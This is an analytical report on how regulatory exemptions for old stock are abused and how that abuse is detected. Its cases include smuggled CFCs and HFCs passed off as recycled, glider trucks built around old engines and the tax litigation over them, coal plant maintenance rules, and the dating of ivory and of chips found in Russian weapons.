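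Dehon's estimate is the most useful because its method is clear. The company estimated total European dealer sales of CFCs from its own market share, then subtracted the legal supply, as in the accounting check described earlier. For 1995 it put sales at 14,000 tonnes, of which 5,000 came from stockpiles and 1,000 from recycling. The other 8,000 tonnes had no legal explanation. The stockpile figure is the weakest. If dealers had drawn 3,000 tonnes more from stockpiles than Dehon thought, the estimate of illegal trade would fall to 5,000 tonnes.

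Brack and colleagues assumed, based partly on seizures and market surveys in a few countries, that illegal trade was 10–20% of legitimate trade. But their figure of 7,000–14,000 tonnes is 10–20% of the 70,000 tonnes that the world produced in 2004, and much of that gas never crossed a border. Taking 10–20% of that year's imports of about 37,000 tonnes would give roughly 3,700–7,500 tonnes.

Prices support the view that the illegal trade was large. Down To Earth quotes Duncan Brack as saying in 1996 that CFC-12 had become 12 times as expensive in the United States since the phase-out but only three to four times as expensive in Europe, where the phase-out had started earlier. In Britain, CFC prices generally stayed flat or rose slowly, but the price of R-502, a refrigerant that Russia did not make, rose quickly. Cheap Russian CFCs explain this difference more simply than large legal stocks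 or weak demand, which should have kept R-502 cheap too, unless dealers had stored unusually little of it.

A source in Britain's environment department told Schoon that smuggling probably existed but was smaller than the makers of CFC substitutes claimed. Those companies had a reason to exaggerate, because cheap smuggled CFCs took sales from them.

### Recycling claims compared with other disguises

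There is no breakdown of the illegal trade of the 1990s by method, but investigators described which methods were common. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, smugglers in most of the American cases from the mid-1990s declared the gas as transit cargo for Latin America or the Caribbean and then sold it in the United States. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes this way, and its manager was sentenced to five years in prison. In Britain, smugglers usually disguised CFCs as other products, such as butane.

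The group also says that false recycling claims were widespread in shipments to both Europe and the United States in the 1990s. But by the end of the decade, Chinese exporters to the EU mostly labelled CFCs as HCFC-22 instead. HCFC-22 was not yet controlled, so this label avoided questions about the gas's history.

Governments have reported 1,107 individual cases of illegal trade to the treaty's secretariat since 2002, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade in controlled substances* (2026). Declaring the wrong substance played a part in 168 cases, or 15%, and false labels in 54, or 5%. These groups overlap, and in another 71 cases the method is unknown. The document has no category for new gas declared as recycled. Some such cases may be among the wrong declarations or the "misuse of exemptions" it also mentions, so their share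 is unknown.

Counting by the disguise used at the border also leaves out how the gas was later sold. CFCs made before the ban were still legal to sell in the United States and the EU, so smugglers who had hidden their gas or called it butane could sell it openly once it was inside, as long as buyers took it for old or recycled stock. Taifun did this. A large part of the smuggled gas was probably sold as exempt stock, even though much of it had entered the country by another method. The main exceptions were gas sold to buyers who knew it was illegal and gas sold under another chemical's name.

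### Why the number of cases says little about the amount of fraud

American prosecutors were far more active than European ones. Between 1998 and mid-2003, 119 defendants pleaded guilty or lost at trial in American smuggling cases, and officials seized 900 tonnes of CFCs. An EU group studying the illegal trade disbanded in 1996 for lack of evidence, according to *Europe illegal ozone altering substances*. Yet Dehon estimates that 6,500 tonnes of illegal CFCs reached the European market that year.

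British customs officers investigated six suspected cases but could not prosecute any of them. The Independent explains that they had relied on documents instead of physical checks, and could do nothing more if the papers were in order and the goods seemed to match. Launderers mainly need good false papers, so checking documents was least likely to catch the most skilled ones.

The detection methods in the Ozone Secretariat's records have the same weakness. Random checks uncovered 253 cases. Officials mentioned portable refrigerant analysers in 13 cases and laboratory tests of cylinders in two. Even those tests mainly show whether a cylinder contains the chemical declared, not whether refrigerant sold as recycled is actually new.

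The geographic distribution of the cases also depends on who reports them. Bulgaria, the United States, Poland and Lithuania account for 706 of the 1,107. About 153 cases were still under investigation or in court.

The official records also miss seizures that are already public. Governments had reported 559 cases for 2002 to early 2023, covering about 1,781 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency found 638 cases in public sources for roughly the same period, with more than three times the total weight, though neither total includes undetected trade.

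Comparing records sometimes reveals illegal imports that border inspections miss. Kroy, a Miami company, illegally imported 418 tonnes of HCFC-22 between 2007 and 2009, and American officials caught it by comparing EPA data with customs data. Kroy had declared the gas as legal HFCs, so this was ordinary smuggling.

### Are traders making the same claim about HFCs?

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many machines. They do little harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase them down too. The EU had begun to limit its HFC supply in 2015. By 2018, when the limit had fallen by 37%, prices had peaked at six to 13 times their original level.

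Illegal trade followed, and the Environmental Investigation Agency estimates that it amounted to 20–30% of legal trade in the EU in 2021. EFCTC's *Illegal Refrigerant Imports Could Be As Much As One Third* (2020), which draws on trade data from the consultancy Oxera, put it at up to 33% of the legal quota for 2018. As with CFCs, these figures include every method of illegal trade. Many of the Polish cases in the Ozone Secretariat's database involve a few undeclared cylinders carried over the border, and some smugglers hid the gas in fuel tanks fitted to their vehicles.

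A newer EU rule has made it attractive to falsely claim that gas is reclaimed. Under a 2024 regulation, technicians may not service stationary refrigeration equipment with new HFCs that have a global warming potential above 2,500, meaning they warm the climate more than 2,500 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. This rules out new R-404A, a common refrigerant in shops and factories with a potential of 3,922, but reclaimed R-404A remains legal. As with CFCs, owners of existing machines may use old gas but not identical new gas.

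Cooling Post's *Virgin R404A refrigerant being sold as reclaimed* reports a warning from a Polish reclamation company that sellers are already passing off new gas as reclaimed. EFCTC's *Illegal Imports of F-gases Round-up* (2025) also mentions deliberate mislabelling of new R-404A and R-507 as recycled, but it cites Cooling Post, so it is not independent confirmation. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Fakes Frauds and F Gases* (2026) calls on the EU to close the loopholes that allow this mislabelling.

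These sources make it likely that some sellers are abusing the exemption, but they do not show how many. The Polish company competes directly with anyone selling cheap new gas as reclaimed, so it is well placed to notice fraud but also has an interest in complaining about it. Governments reported 321 new cases of illegal trade between April 2025 and April 2026, and the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the methods does not mention false claims about reclaimed gas. Officials could easily have missed such claims, given how they usually detect cases. The treaty's members did discuss import and export controls for used, recycled and reclaimed substances in July 2026, according to Refindustry's *EIA flags illegal refrigerant trade risks ahead of MOP38* (2026).

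The evidence for HCFC-22 is even weaker. Recycled and reclaimed HCFC-22 is still legal to sell in the United States, which gives sellers a similar opportunity to pass off new gas as recycled. But the September 2025 conviction that Refindustry describes was for illegally importing the gas, which border officers intercepted at the San Ysidro crossing.

Other sellers mislabel R-404A as a different refrigerant. A Spanish trade association reports a worrying increase in R-404A and R-507 sold cheaply as R-449A or R-448A, which have less effect on the climate, according to Cooling Post. The Italian supplier General Gas identified one such cylinder using gas chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components. That test would not settle the Polish company's complaint, because new and reclaimed R-404A should contain the same mixture.

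## Sales and approval records: new machines under an old identity

Refrigerant traders had to lie about where their gas came from, but manufacturers can sometimes get a similar result openly, by building a largely new machine around an old part that carries the exemption. Sales estimates, tax cases and company spending therefore show how common this was and how much it mattered. The cases below involve extending the life of old equipment, in some cases lawfully and in others subject to dispute. The nearest to a false claim about the past is a tax dispute over trucks, in which the appeals court did not find fraud.

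### How a new truck could have an old engine

A glider kit is a new truck without an engine, transmission or rear axle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Glider Kit, Engine, and Vehicle Regulations*, four large American truck brands sell the kits, and other companies complete them, often with remanufactured engines salvaged from older trucks. An ordinary use for a kit is to save a fairly new engine after a crash by putting it into a new body.

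The kits became more attractive when the United States tightened its emission standards for diesel engines, beginning in 2007 and taking full effect in 2010. The new standards cut the limit for nitrogen oxides, harmful exhaust gases, to 0.2 grams per brake horsepower-hour (a unit of engine work), from 4 grams for engines made between 1998 and 2003. The limit for particulate matter, or soot, fell from 0.1 to 0.01 grams.

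A remanufactured engine, however, had to meet only the standards for the year of its original manufacture, even inside a new truck. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interim provisions* for heavy vehicles exempted trucks built before 2018 from the usual ban on installing out-of-date engines, as long as the engine came from model year 2013 or earlier. A company could therefore legally build a truck in 2015 around a 1999 engine, whose limit for nitrogen oxides was 20 times the current one.

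The table gives EPA's 2016 estimate of annual sales, from the Environmental Defense Fund's *Emission and Health Effects of Glider Vehicles*.

| Year | Estimated glider sales |
|---|---:|
| 2009 and earlier | 500 a year |
| 2010 | 1,250 |
| 2011 | 2,000 |
| 2012 | 2,750 |
| 2013 | 3,500 |
| 2014 | 4,250 |
| 2015 | 10,000 |
| 2016 | 10,000 |

These yearly figures are estimates. From 2009 to 2014 they rise by exactly 750 a year, so EPA probably drew a straight line between two estimates. EPA assumed the 10,000 figure, which it considered consistent with public comments on its proposed rule.

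A tax ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives a firmer number. According to *Fitzgerald Truck Parts and Sales, LLC v. United States of America* (2025), the Tennessee company sold 12,830 gliders between 2012 and 2017. EPA's estimates for those six years total 40,500, which would give Fitzgerald a little under a third of the market. Fitzgerald alone sold about 2,100 gliders a year, several times what EPA thinks the whole industry sold a year before 2010.

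EPA (2015) concluded that the increase was an attempt to get around the 2010 standards. The timing supports this but does not prove it, because gliders also cost about 25% less than new trucks, and their makers said they used less fuel and needed less maintenance.

The age of the engines is better evidence. Most gliders had engines from model year 2001 or earlier. If assemblers had mainly been salvaging good engines from recent crashes, many would have been newer. The other attractions also came partly from the weaker standards, since modern exhaust-cleaning equipment uses energy and so reduces fuel efficiency.

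### What the gliders emitted

In 2017 EPA's vehicle laboratory tested two gliders on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a truck run at speed without moving. The gliders were from model years 2016 and 2017, but their engines dated from 1998 to 2002. It compared them with conventional tractors (the front part of a tractor-trailer) from 2014 and 2015. At a steady highway speed, the gliders emitted about 43 times as much nitrogen oxides and 55 times as much particulate matter. In tests with changing speeds, they emitted four to five times as much nitrogen oxides and 50 to 450 times as much particulate matter.

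EPA tested only two trucks, both on loan, and one had already covered 179,273 miles. Researchers at Tennessee Tech University asked why EPA had not tested a freshly remanufactured engine. EPA replied that it had not set out to check whether remanufactured engines met its engine requirements. Some members of Congress questioned the laboratory's contacts with truck makers that competed with the glider companies. An EPA official answered that the staff had designed and carried out the tests independently.

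The glider companies' own evidence was a Tennessee Tech study, which found that remanufactured engines performed roughly as well as new ones. But it covered engines from 2002 to 2007, newer than those in most gliders, and the university later asked EPA not to use the study while it investigated how its staff had produced it. The EPA result is also easier to believe because the old engines' legal limits were much looser. An engine that meets a 1999 standard can still emit 20 times the nitrogen oxides allowed from a 2015 engine.

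In EPA's tests, gliders emitted 10–20% less greenhouse gas than the conventional trucks, though this figure leaves out differences in air resistance. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, put the advantage at 4–9%.

Before the tests, EPA had estimated that without new limits, gliders would make up 5% of the heavy tractors on American roads by 2025 but produce about a third of the nitrogen oxides and particulate matter from all those tractors. The estimate assumed sales of 10,000 gliders a year, so lower sales would reduce it. Still, it shows how a small exempt group can undo much of a rule's benefit when the rule has made everything else much cleaner.

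### The 2016 cap

In October 2016 EPA decided that a glider is a new vehicle. The Clean Air Act defines a new motor vehicle as one whose title has never passed to its final buyer. A newly assembled glider qualifies because nobody has owned the truck before, even if its engine had an earlier owner. EPA added that an engine in a new vehicle counts as a new engine.

The rule still allows the kits to be used for their original purpose, salvaging good engines. An assembler may install an older engine if it is still within its official useful life in both years and miles, has run for less than 100,000 miles, or is less than three years old. Further conditions apply in each case.

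Remanufacturing does not reset an engine's age or mileage. *Glider kits and glider vehicles*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the example of an engine made in 2003, remanufactured in 2012 after 350,000 miles, and driven for another 150,000. If an assembler puts that engine into a 2020 glider, the engine counts as 17 years old with 500,000 miles. The assembler also has to prove that the engine qualifies, so an engine without a mileage record cannot qualify as a low-mileage one.

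Under an additional exemption, a small manufacturer that sold at least one glider in 2014 may keep using older engines in as many trucks a year as it built in its best year from 2010 to 2014, up to 300. For 2017 only, EPA let every manufacturer build as many gliders as it had in its best year of that period.

The reference years had ended before EPA issued the rule, so companies could not build extra trucks to raise their allowance. A company could still exaggerate its past production, but EPA could check the claim against sales and tax records.

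Before receiving a kit, a small assembler must give the kit's manufacturer a signed statement that it qualifies and will stay under its limit. EPA can demand a copy. Only a few companies make the kits, so EPA can use their records to check the assemblers' reports. An assembler that is allowed 300 gliders a year but wants to build 1,000 must deceive both EPA and its supplier, or find a supplier willing to cheat.

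The exemption for the engines in these trucks limits the number of new trucks with old engines each year, but it has no expiry date, so it does not end their production.

### The attempt to repeal the cap

Glider companies petitioned EPA to reconsider the requirements, and in November 2017 the agency, under a new administration, proposed to drop them. EPA's *Repeal of Emission Requirements for Glider Vehicles, Glider Engines, and Glider Kits* argued that gliders are not "new motor vehicles" after all, because when Congress wrote the law in the 1960s, it had in mind a showroom-new vehicle made entirely of new parts.

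But under this reading, a manufacturer could avoid the standards by installing a single used part. Opponents warned that the reading could "effectively nullify" EPA's power over new vehicles. They included Volvo, Daimler and Navistar, which had invested in cleaner engines, although some of them also sold glider kits. Twelve state attorneys general also objected.

The repeal failed for procedural reasons. In 2018 the White House budget office rejected EPA's draft because it did not analyze the effects on pollution. That July, EPA announced that it would not enforce the production limits for the time being. A federal court blocked the announcement 12 days later, and EPA withdrew it the following week. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Failed to Develop Required Cost and Benefit Analyses* (2019) found that the agency had also failed to assess how the repeal would affect children's health.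 By then EPA had shelved the proposal, and the limits had been in force since 2018, according to Overdrive's *EPA erred in pursuit to repeal glider kit regs, watchdog finds*.

The cap also survived a much larger repeal in February 2026, when EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. DieselNet's *US EPA repeals GHG Endangerment Finding* (2026) notes that the repeal did not change the rules on nitrogen oxides and particulate matter. In August 2026, federal regulations still required a glider's engine to meet the pollution standards for the year the truck was built, except for younger engines and the small companies' 300 trucks.

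### The same trucks in tax law

The United States normally charges a 12% tax on the first retail sale of a heavy truck. In 1997 Congress exempted repaired or modified trucks, as long as the work costs no more than 75% of the price of a comparable new truck. Fitzgerald paid no tax on its 12,830 gliders because it considered them repaired old trucks.

The company's costs were well below the limit. It spent about $4,000 on a salvaged engine and about $110,000 on the rest of the truck. The total of $114,000 was 54% of the price of a comparable new truck, which sold for around $210,000. The engine, which helped the truck count as "old", made up only 3.5% of the cost.

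The tax authorities demanded about $268 million in tax, penalties and interest, arguing that installing an old engine in an otherwise new truck is not a repair. The Sixth Circuit accepted that such work goes beyond the ordinary meaning of "repair", but ruled that Congress had set a cost limit instead, so it does not matter how much of the truck is new if the cost is below 75%.

Another appeals court had reached the same conclusion about Schneider, a trucking company that used glider kits to overhaul 982 of its own tractors (Justia, *Schneider National Leasing Inc v. United States*, 2021). The government argued that the same identifiable truck must exist before and after the work, and suggested that the parts that make a truck move are its permanent core. The judges pointed out that the exemption expressly covers wrecked trucks, which may need a new engine. The government could not offer a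 workable test, based on the law's wording, for when the old truck had ceased to exist.

Fitzgerald had won before a jury, but the government won on appeal because of a second condition. The exemption applies only if the old truck was taxable when new, which excludes trucks such as those sold abroad or to a state or local government. Schneider had overhauled trucks it already owned. Fitzgerald had started by buying whole used trucks and taking out the engines itself, but by 2012 it was mostly buying loose engines and transmissions from salvage yards, often without knowing the identification numbers of the trucks they came from.

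*Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Haungs and Rennie, 2025) reports that Fitzgerald stated in its refund claims that it had bought the used trucks and that they had been "previously taxed." Evidence at the trial suggested that some of the trucks came from government agencies or had first been sold in Canada or Mexico. This resembles laundering in one respect, because the company claimed a history it could not document. But the brief presents the government's side, and a company can make a false statement unknowingly.

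Fitzgerald also argued that the condition covers the kind of truck, so a normally taxable model would qualify regardless of who first bought it. Under this type-based reading, an individual truck's history would not matter. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court treated the exemption as item-based, required proof for each truck, and sent the case back to establish how many qualified. In January 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. Bloomberg Tax's *Supreme Court Skips Truck Maker’s $500 Million Excise Tax Case* (2026) reports that the bill had reached $500 million by then.

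### Coal plants and "routine maintenance"

Coal plants raise the same question on a larger scale, because a plant can run for decades while its owner replaces nearly every part. Rules under the Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to install expensive pollution controls but exempted existing ones. Under New Source Review, a permit programme that grew out of the act, an existing plant loses its exemption if its owner makes a "major modification," a change that significantly increases its emissions.

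EPA's regulations exempted "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" but did not define it. Officials instead weighed the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. An owner who replaces a large section of worn boiler tubes could call the work routine because many plants do it. The government could answer that each boiler needs it only once or twice in its life, and that it lets an old unit run many more hours a year.

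In 2003 EPA tried to make the test more predictable. Under its new rule, replacing equipment with its functional equivalent would count as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the price of replacing the whole unit and didn't change the unit's basic design. An owner could have rebuilt most of a unit through a series of jobs, each below the limit. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006 because the act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions.

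Meanwhile, the government was suing companies that it accused of passing off major upgrades as maintenance. By the mid-2000s, nine large electricity companies had agreed to settlements involving $3.9 billion of pollution-control equipment. The government also settled with 17 oil refining companies and a dozen ethanol producers. Losing the exemption was therefore expensive, but the settlements don't establish how much of the disputed work was unlawful, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

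The exemption gives owners an incentive to keep old plants running, but Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) write that owners may also neglect these plants if they fear that an upgrade will end the exemption. A neglected plant may burn more coal for the same amount of electricity.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found evidence that when the government enforced New Source Review more strictly, owners cut capital spending at the plants most at risk of losing their exemption. Stricter enforcement therefore seems to have discouraged owners from extending the lives of some plants. They detected no effect on emissions or on other inputs, though a small effect might not show up in the data.

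Heutel (2011), in *Plant vintages, grandfathering, and environmental policy*, used data on individual boilers to model how electricity companies decide when to invest, then simulated tougher standards for new plants. The simulated companies invested less in new boilers, as the theory of these exemptions predicts. But sulphur dioxide emissions did not rise, because the companies cut back mainly on coal boilers and less on cleaner oil and gas ones.

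This result weakens the claim that exemptions for old plants must make pollution worse when standards tighten. But the figures come from a simulation, and the result depends on companies having cleaner fuels to choose from. Glider buyers had no similar option, and those who chose a glider instead of a new truck usually got a much dirtier engine.

### When is a modified machine new?

One truck can be new under one law and old under another. An example is a glider that a company assembles in 2018 from a new kit and an old truck's transmission, drive axles and 1999 engine.

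| Rule | What decides whether the machine is new | Result for this glider |
|---|---|---|
| Emission rules before the 2016 reform | The engine's original model year | Old |
| Emission rules since 2018 | The date of assembly, with exceptions for younger engines and small companies | New, unless a small company builds it within its limit |
| Federal truck safety standards | Whether the engine, transmission and drive axles are all used, and at least two come from the same vehicle | Old |
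| Rules on electronic logging of drivers' hours | Whether the engine is from before model year 2000, under guidance from 2017 | Old |
| Truck sales tax | Whether the work cost more than 75% of a new truck's price, and whether the original truck was taxable | Old, if the seller can prove the truck's history |

The consequences extend beyond pollution and tax to safety. The Congressional Research Service notes that gliders of this kind do not need electronic stability control, which regulators expected to prevent 40–56% of certain rollover crashes. Such a truck can have a modern cab but lack safety equipment required on other trucks built in the same year.

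A rule that depends on one old part is easy to apply but easy to exploit if the part is cheap and plentiful. Fitzgerald used a $4,000 engine to get exemptions for a truck worth about 30 times as much. Basing the rule on the date of assembly instead prevents this but also blocks reasonable repairs, so EPA made exceptions for engines with years of normal use left.

Cost limits are predictable, but owners can plan around them, and the amount spent may have little to do with the harm. A cheap change to a boiler can let it burn far more coal, while an expensive new cab doesn't change a truck's exhaust. The broader test for coal plants comes closer to the harm because it includes emissions, but it led to years of litigation over what counts as routine. The EU's AI Act also uses a test of degree, since some of its exemptions depend on whether a system's design has changed significantly.

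The burden of proof can matter as much as the definition. When a salvage yard separates an engine from its truck, the engine may be sold without the truck's records. If the government had to prove that each of Fitzgerald's 12,830 donor trucks was ineligible, missing records would protect Fitzgerald. The appeals court's ruling puts the burden on the seller, so missing records count against Fitzgerald, and the next buyer of a salvaged engine has a reason to ask for the old truck's identification number.

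## Physical dating: measurements that tell new from old

An inspector who doubts a seller's papers can sometimes determine the age of the goods instead. Some goods, such as ivory, can be dated from the material itself, while others, such as chips, may carry a date marked by the manufacturer. If individual items can't be dated, scientists may still be able to measure the total amount of a substance and compare it with what the old stock could have supplied, as they did for CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam.

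In each of these cases, a measurement was used to test whether old stock explained what investigators were finding. None is a clear case of laundering through an exemption, though one, involving an ivory stockpile, comes close.

### CFC-11: more gas than old foam should release

Reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero from 2006, four years before the Montreal Protocol's final deadline. Foam made earlier leaks the gas for decades, which the treaty allows. Scientists call the gas still held in foam and equipment the "bank." One estimate put it at 1.42 million tonnes in 2008.

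As with refrigerants, a chemical test cannot tell new CFC-11 from old. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, worked from the total instead. They collected air about once a week at 12 remote sites, six of which also had instruments that tested the air several times a day. CFC-11 breaks down in the upper atmosphere at a roughly known rate, so they could calculate emissions:

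emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year, but by 2015–2017 the fall had slowed to 1.0 parts per trillion a year. Emissions, estimated with a simple model of the atmosphere, rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in the earlier period to 67,000 in 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

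The innocent explanation was that old foam had begun to leak faster, perhaps because builders were demolishing the buildings that contained it. The bank held enough gas to supply an extra 13,000 tonnes a year for more than a century, so its size could not rule this out, but the rate of leakage was a better test. Emissions of 54,000 tonnes were 3.8% of the 2008 bank. Without new production, the bank would have shrunk to about 1.1 million tonnes by 2014, and emissions of 67,000 tonnes would have been about 6% of it. In a fuller calculation, Montzka and colleagues found that the share leaking each year would have had to double in about 15 years.

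Researchers considered it improbable that demolition explained the rise in CFC-11 emissions. Demolition should release only a little gas, and the amount should grow slowly. An increase from demolition should also have started in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions fell between 2008 and 2014.

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%, which suggested that the extra gas came from the north. After 2012, autumn air at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii that was rich in industrial gases from eastern Asia also began to contain more CFC-11.

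The main uncertainty was changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere, which can alter how much CFC-11 remains near the ground even if emissions stay the same. More detailed simulations suggested that the simple model might have overstated the increase by as much as half. But when the researchers held emissions constant in these simulations, the concentration fell faster than it had in reality, and the gap between the hemispheres did not widen. Circulation could therefore explain only part of the change. A later analysis that corrected for circulation still found that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 7,000, between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018.

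In 2019 Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40–60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern mainland China. Nobody had identified the source of the rest. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, were also higher than expected in eastern China after 2013. Leaking foam would not explain the extra carbon tetrachloride, although it also has industrial sources other than CFC-11 production.

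### Evidence from the factories, and the later fall

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Blowing It* (2018) presents evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces used CFC-11 to make foam. Executives described this as common practice, and the group calculated that use at the level they reported could explain most of the extra emissions. According to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018), the group had asked 21 producers, so all but three confirmed using it. Laboratories later found CFC-11 in all three foam samples they tested from these companies.

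Official inspections found much less. VASA's *Crackdown on illegal CFCs* (2018) reports that Chinese authorities investigated 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in samples from ten. They also closed two illegal production sites and recovered almost 30 tons of the gas, about 0.2% of one year's extra emissions. Some companies may have got rid of their CFC-11 after the publicity that summer. The campaigners may also have approached companies more likely than average to use it.

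Global CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly. Measurements published in 2021 showed that they were 18,000 tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2018, give or take 6,000, and back to about their 2008–2012 level. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017. This is further evidence against the foam explanation, because inspecting factories would not stop foam in old buildings from leaking. Carbon tetrachloride emissions in the region had fallen one to two years earlier, as expected if factories stopped making CFC-11 before foam companies used up their supplies.

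The CFC-11 case shows that emissions from old stock can mask new production. Scientists expected some gas to leak from old foam, so an illegal source could add to those emissions for several years before they were confident that something was wrong. Some foam makers kept a legal substitute "just for show," PlasticsToday reports, to make it look as if they used a different chemical. The case does not show that anyone sold new CFC-11 as old.

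The illegal production has also made the next check harder. Most of the new gas went into foam and has not yet escaped. Estimates of the amount added to the bank by the start of 2020 range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes. As this gas leaks over the coming decades, scientists will be unable to distinguish it from gas leaking from lawful old foam, and they will have a less certain estimate of the starting bank to compare the leaks with.

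### Ivory: when did the elephant die?

Countries agreed in 1989 to ban international trade in ivory, but governments and private owners still hold tusks from before then. When customs officers seize ivory, it could come from recent poaching or from these stockpiles. Researchers who estimate how many elephants poachers kill usually assume that seized ivory is recent. If traffickers were mostly selling old tusks, those estimates would be too high.

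Carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, can be used to check the age of ivory. Nuclear weapons tests, mainly in the early 1960s, nearly doubled the amount of it in the atmosphere, and the level has been falling ever since. Plants absorb the carbon and elephants eat the plants, so each new layer of a tusk has roughly the carbon-14 level of its time. The last layer to form lies next to the hollow at the base of the tusk, and its carbon-14 level gives an approximate date of the elephant's death.

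Cerling, Barnette and colleagues (2016), in *Radiocarbon dating of seized ivory confirms rapid decline in African elephant populations*, calibrated the clock with 14 elephant hairs collected on known dates between 2001 and 2013. The hairs fitted a straight line:

F = 11.09197 − 0.0049928 × year

F is the carbon-14 level relative to a standard close to the level before the nuclear tests. For example, a reading of 1.05 in a tusk dates the animal's death to about April 2011. If customs officers had seized the tusk in January 2013, the seizure would have come about 21 months after the death.

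F falls by only 0.005 a year, so small measurement errors matter. Repeated tests of the same ivory powder had a standard deviation of 0.0032, equivalent to about eight months. With the uncertainty in the line included, the 95% margin was about 19 months either way. One tusk seized in August 2010 appeared to come from an elephant that died ten months after the seizure.

A single reading can also fit two dates, because carbon-14 rose before it fell. The team therefore tested inner and outer layers of some tusks. The inner layers, which are younger, had less carbon-14, so these tusks had grown while the level was falling. The team assumed the same of the rest.

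Researchers dated 231 tusks from 14 large seizures made between 2002 and 2014. About 90% came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure. Only one came from an elephant that had died more than six years before, at an estimated 19 years. A 19-month margin of error hardly affects this result, because tusks from before the 1989 ban would have been at least 13 years old even in the earliest seizure.

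The sample from each seizure was small, often only 10 to 14 tusks. If a tenth of a shipment were old, a random sample of ten would miss all the old tusks about a third of the time. The combined samples give stronger evidence, because if 5% of the ivory in these shipments had been old, the team should have found about 12 old tusks, and they found one. But the study covered only seizures of at least half a ton, so it cannot show how much old ivory traffickers move in small parcels or how honestly shops describe what they sell.

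A carving would also be harder to date. Tusks thicken by about 7 millimetres a year, so ivory 7 centimetres from the central hollow formed about ten years before the last layer. A carver who used only the outer part of a tusk could make an object whose ivory formed before a ban, even though poachers killed the elephant afterwards.

### A stockpile that did leak

Cerling, Brown and colleagues (2022) later found an exception. In *14-Carbon demonstrates that some illegal ivory is being taken from government stockpiles*, they dated tusks from four seizures made between 2017 and 2019. The median lag was again less than three years in the Angolan, Hong Kong and Singaporean seizures, but nine of the 11 tusks from the Ugandan seizure came from elephants that had died more than 30 years earlier, between 1985 and 1988.

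Some of the Ugandan tusks had inventory marks from a Burundian government stockpile, which officials had catalogued and sealed in containers in 1989. Given the marks and the dates, tusks were probably stolen from the stockpile. The team chose equal numbers of tusks with and without marks, so the nine tusks can't be used to estimate what share of the whole shipment was old.

The dates also raise doubts about the original inventory. In 1989 a representative of CITES, the treaty that governs trade in endangered species, catalogued 84 tons of ivory in Burundi and concluded that most of it was old. But the nine tusks came from elephants that had died only one to four years before the inspection, so Cerling and colleagues suggest that much of the stockpile may have been recent too.

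If so, somebody may have passed off new ivory as old stock during the inspection. That would closely resemble laundering, but dates from nine tusks cannot establish the age of 84 tons of ivory. The dates also do not show who described the ivory as old or whether they knew that was false.

### Date codes on parts from Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, many governments tightened their restrictions on selling electronics to Russia. Investigators continued to find Western chips in Russian weapons. Russia could have stockpiled these chips before the restrictions were tightened or obtained them afterwards through smugglers and middlemen.

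Many electronic parts have a code that shows when they were made, sometimes to the week. Early finds in Russian weapons were mostly consistent with stockpiling. HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022) reports that the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, studied 27 weapons and military systems and found that Russia had acquired the technology in the years before the invasion. Militarnyi's *Russia assembles weapons from foreign components of several manufacturers* reports that Conflict Armament Research, a British group that examines weapons recovered in wars, identified 650 different components from 144 manufacturers during its own inspections in Ukraine. Some dated from 2021. These parts were older than the 2022 restrictions, but many were newer than the sanctions that followed Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

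Later inspections produced more precise dates, for whole weapons as well as for parts.

| Weapon | What had the date | Date of manufacture | Used or recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Kh-101 cruise missile | The missile | April–June 2018 | June 2022 |
| Kh-101 | The missile | October–December 2019 | October 2022 |
| Kh-101 | The missile | July–September 2022 | November 2022 |
| Kh-101 | The missile | October–November 2022 | November 2022 |
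| Iranian Shahed-136 drone | A voltage converter | 9–15 January 2023 | April 2023 |
| North Korean ballistic missile | About half of more than 290 foreign parts | Mostly 2021–2023 | January 2024 |

The missile dates come from Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* (2022). Investigators inferred them from a 13-digit production code on the wreckage. When they examined seven more Kh-101s in November 2023, they found that Russia had fired three within two months of production and another three within three months.

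These dates show that Russia was still making missiles, but a new missile can contain old chips. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions and KSE Institute overlooked this when they cited the missile dates as evidence that the components "are not from old stocks." Conflict Armament Research could date some parts in Russian weapons to a year, and most of those were from 2014 to 2021. One of its researchers accepted that Russia might have had large stocks of components from before the war, according to a news report reposted by Mamul.am.

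Dates on the parts are better evidence. In March 2023, Conflict Armament Research found for the first time that Russian weapons contained components made after the invasion, which Russia could not have stockpiled before the war. The organization's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) describes a converter that went from its manufacturer to a battlefield in Ukraine in about 14 weeks. But the converter was in an Iranian drone, so it is evidence about Iran's suppliers, not Russia's.

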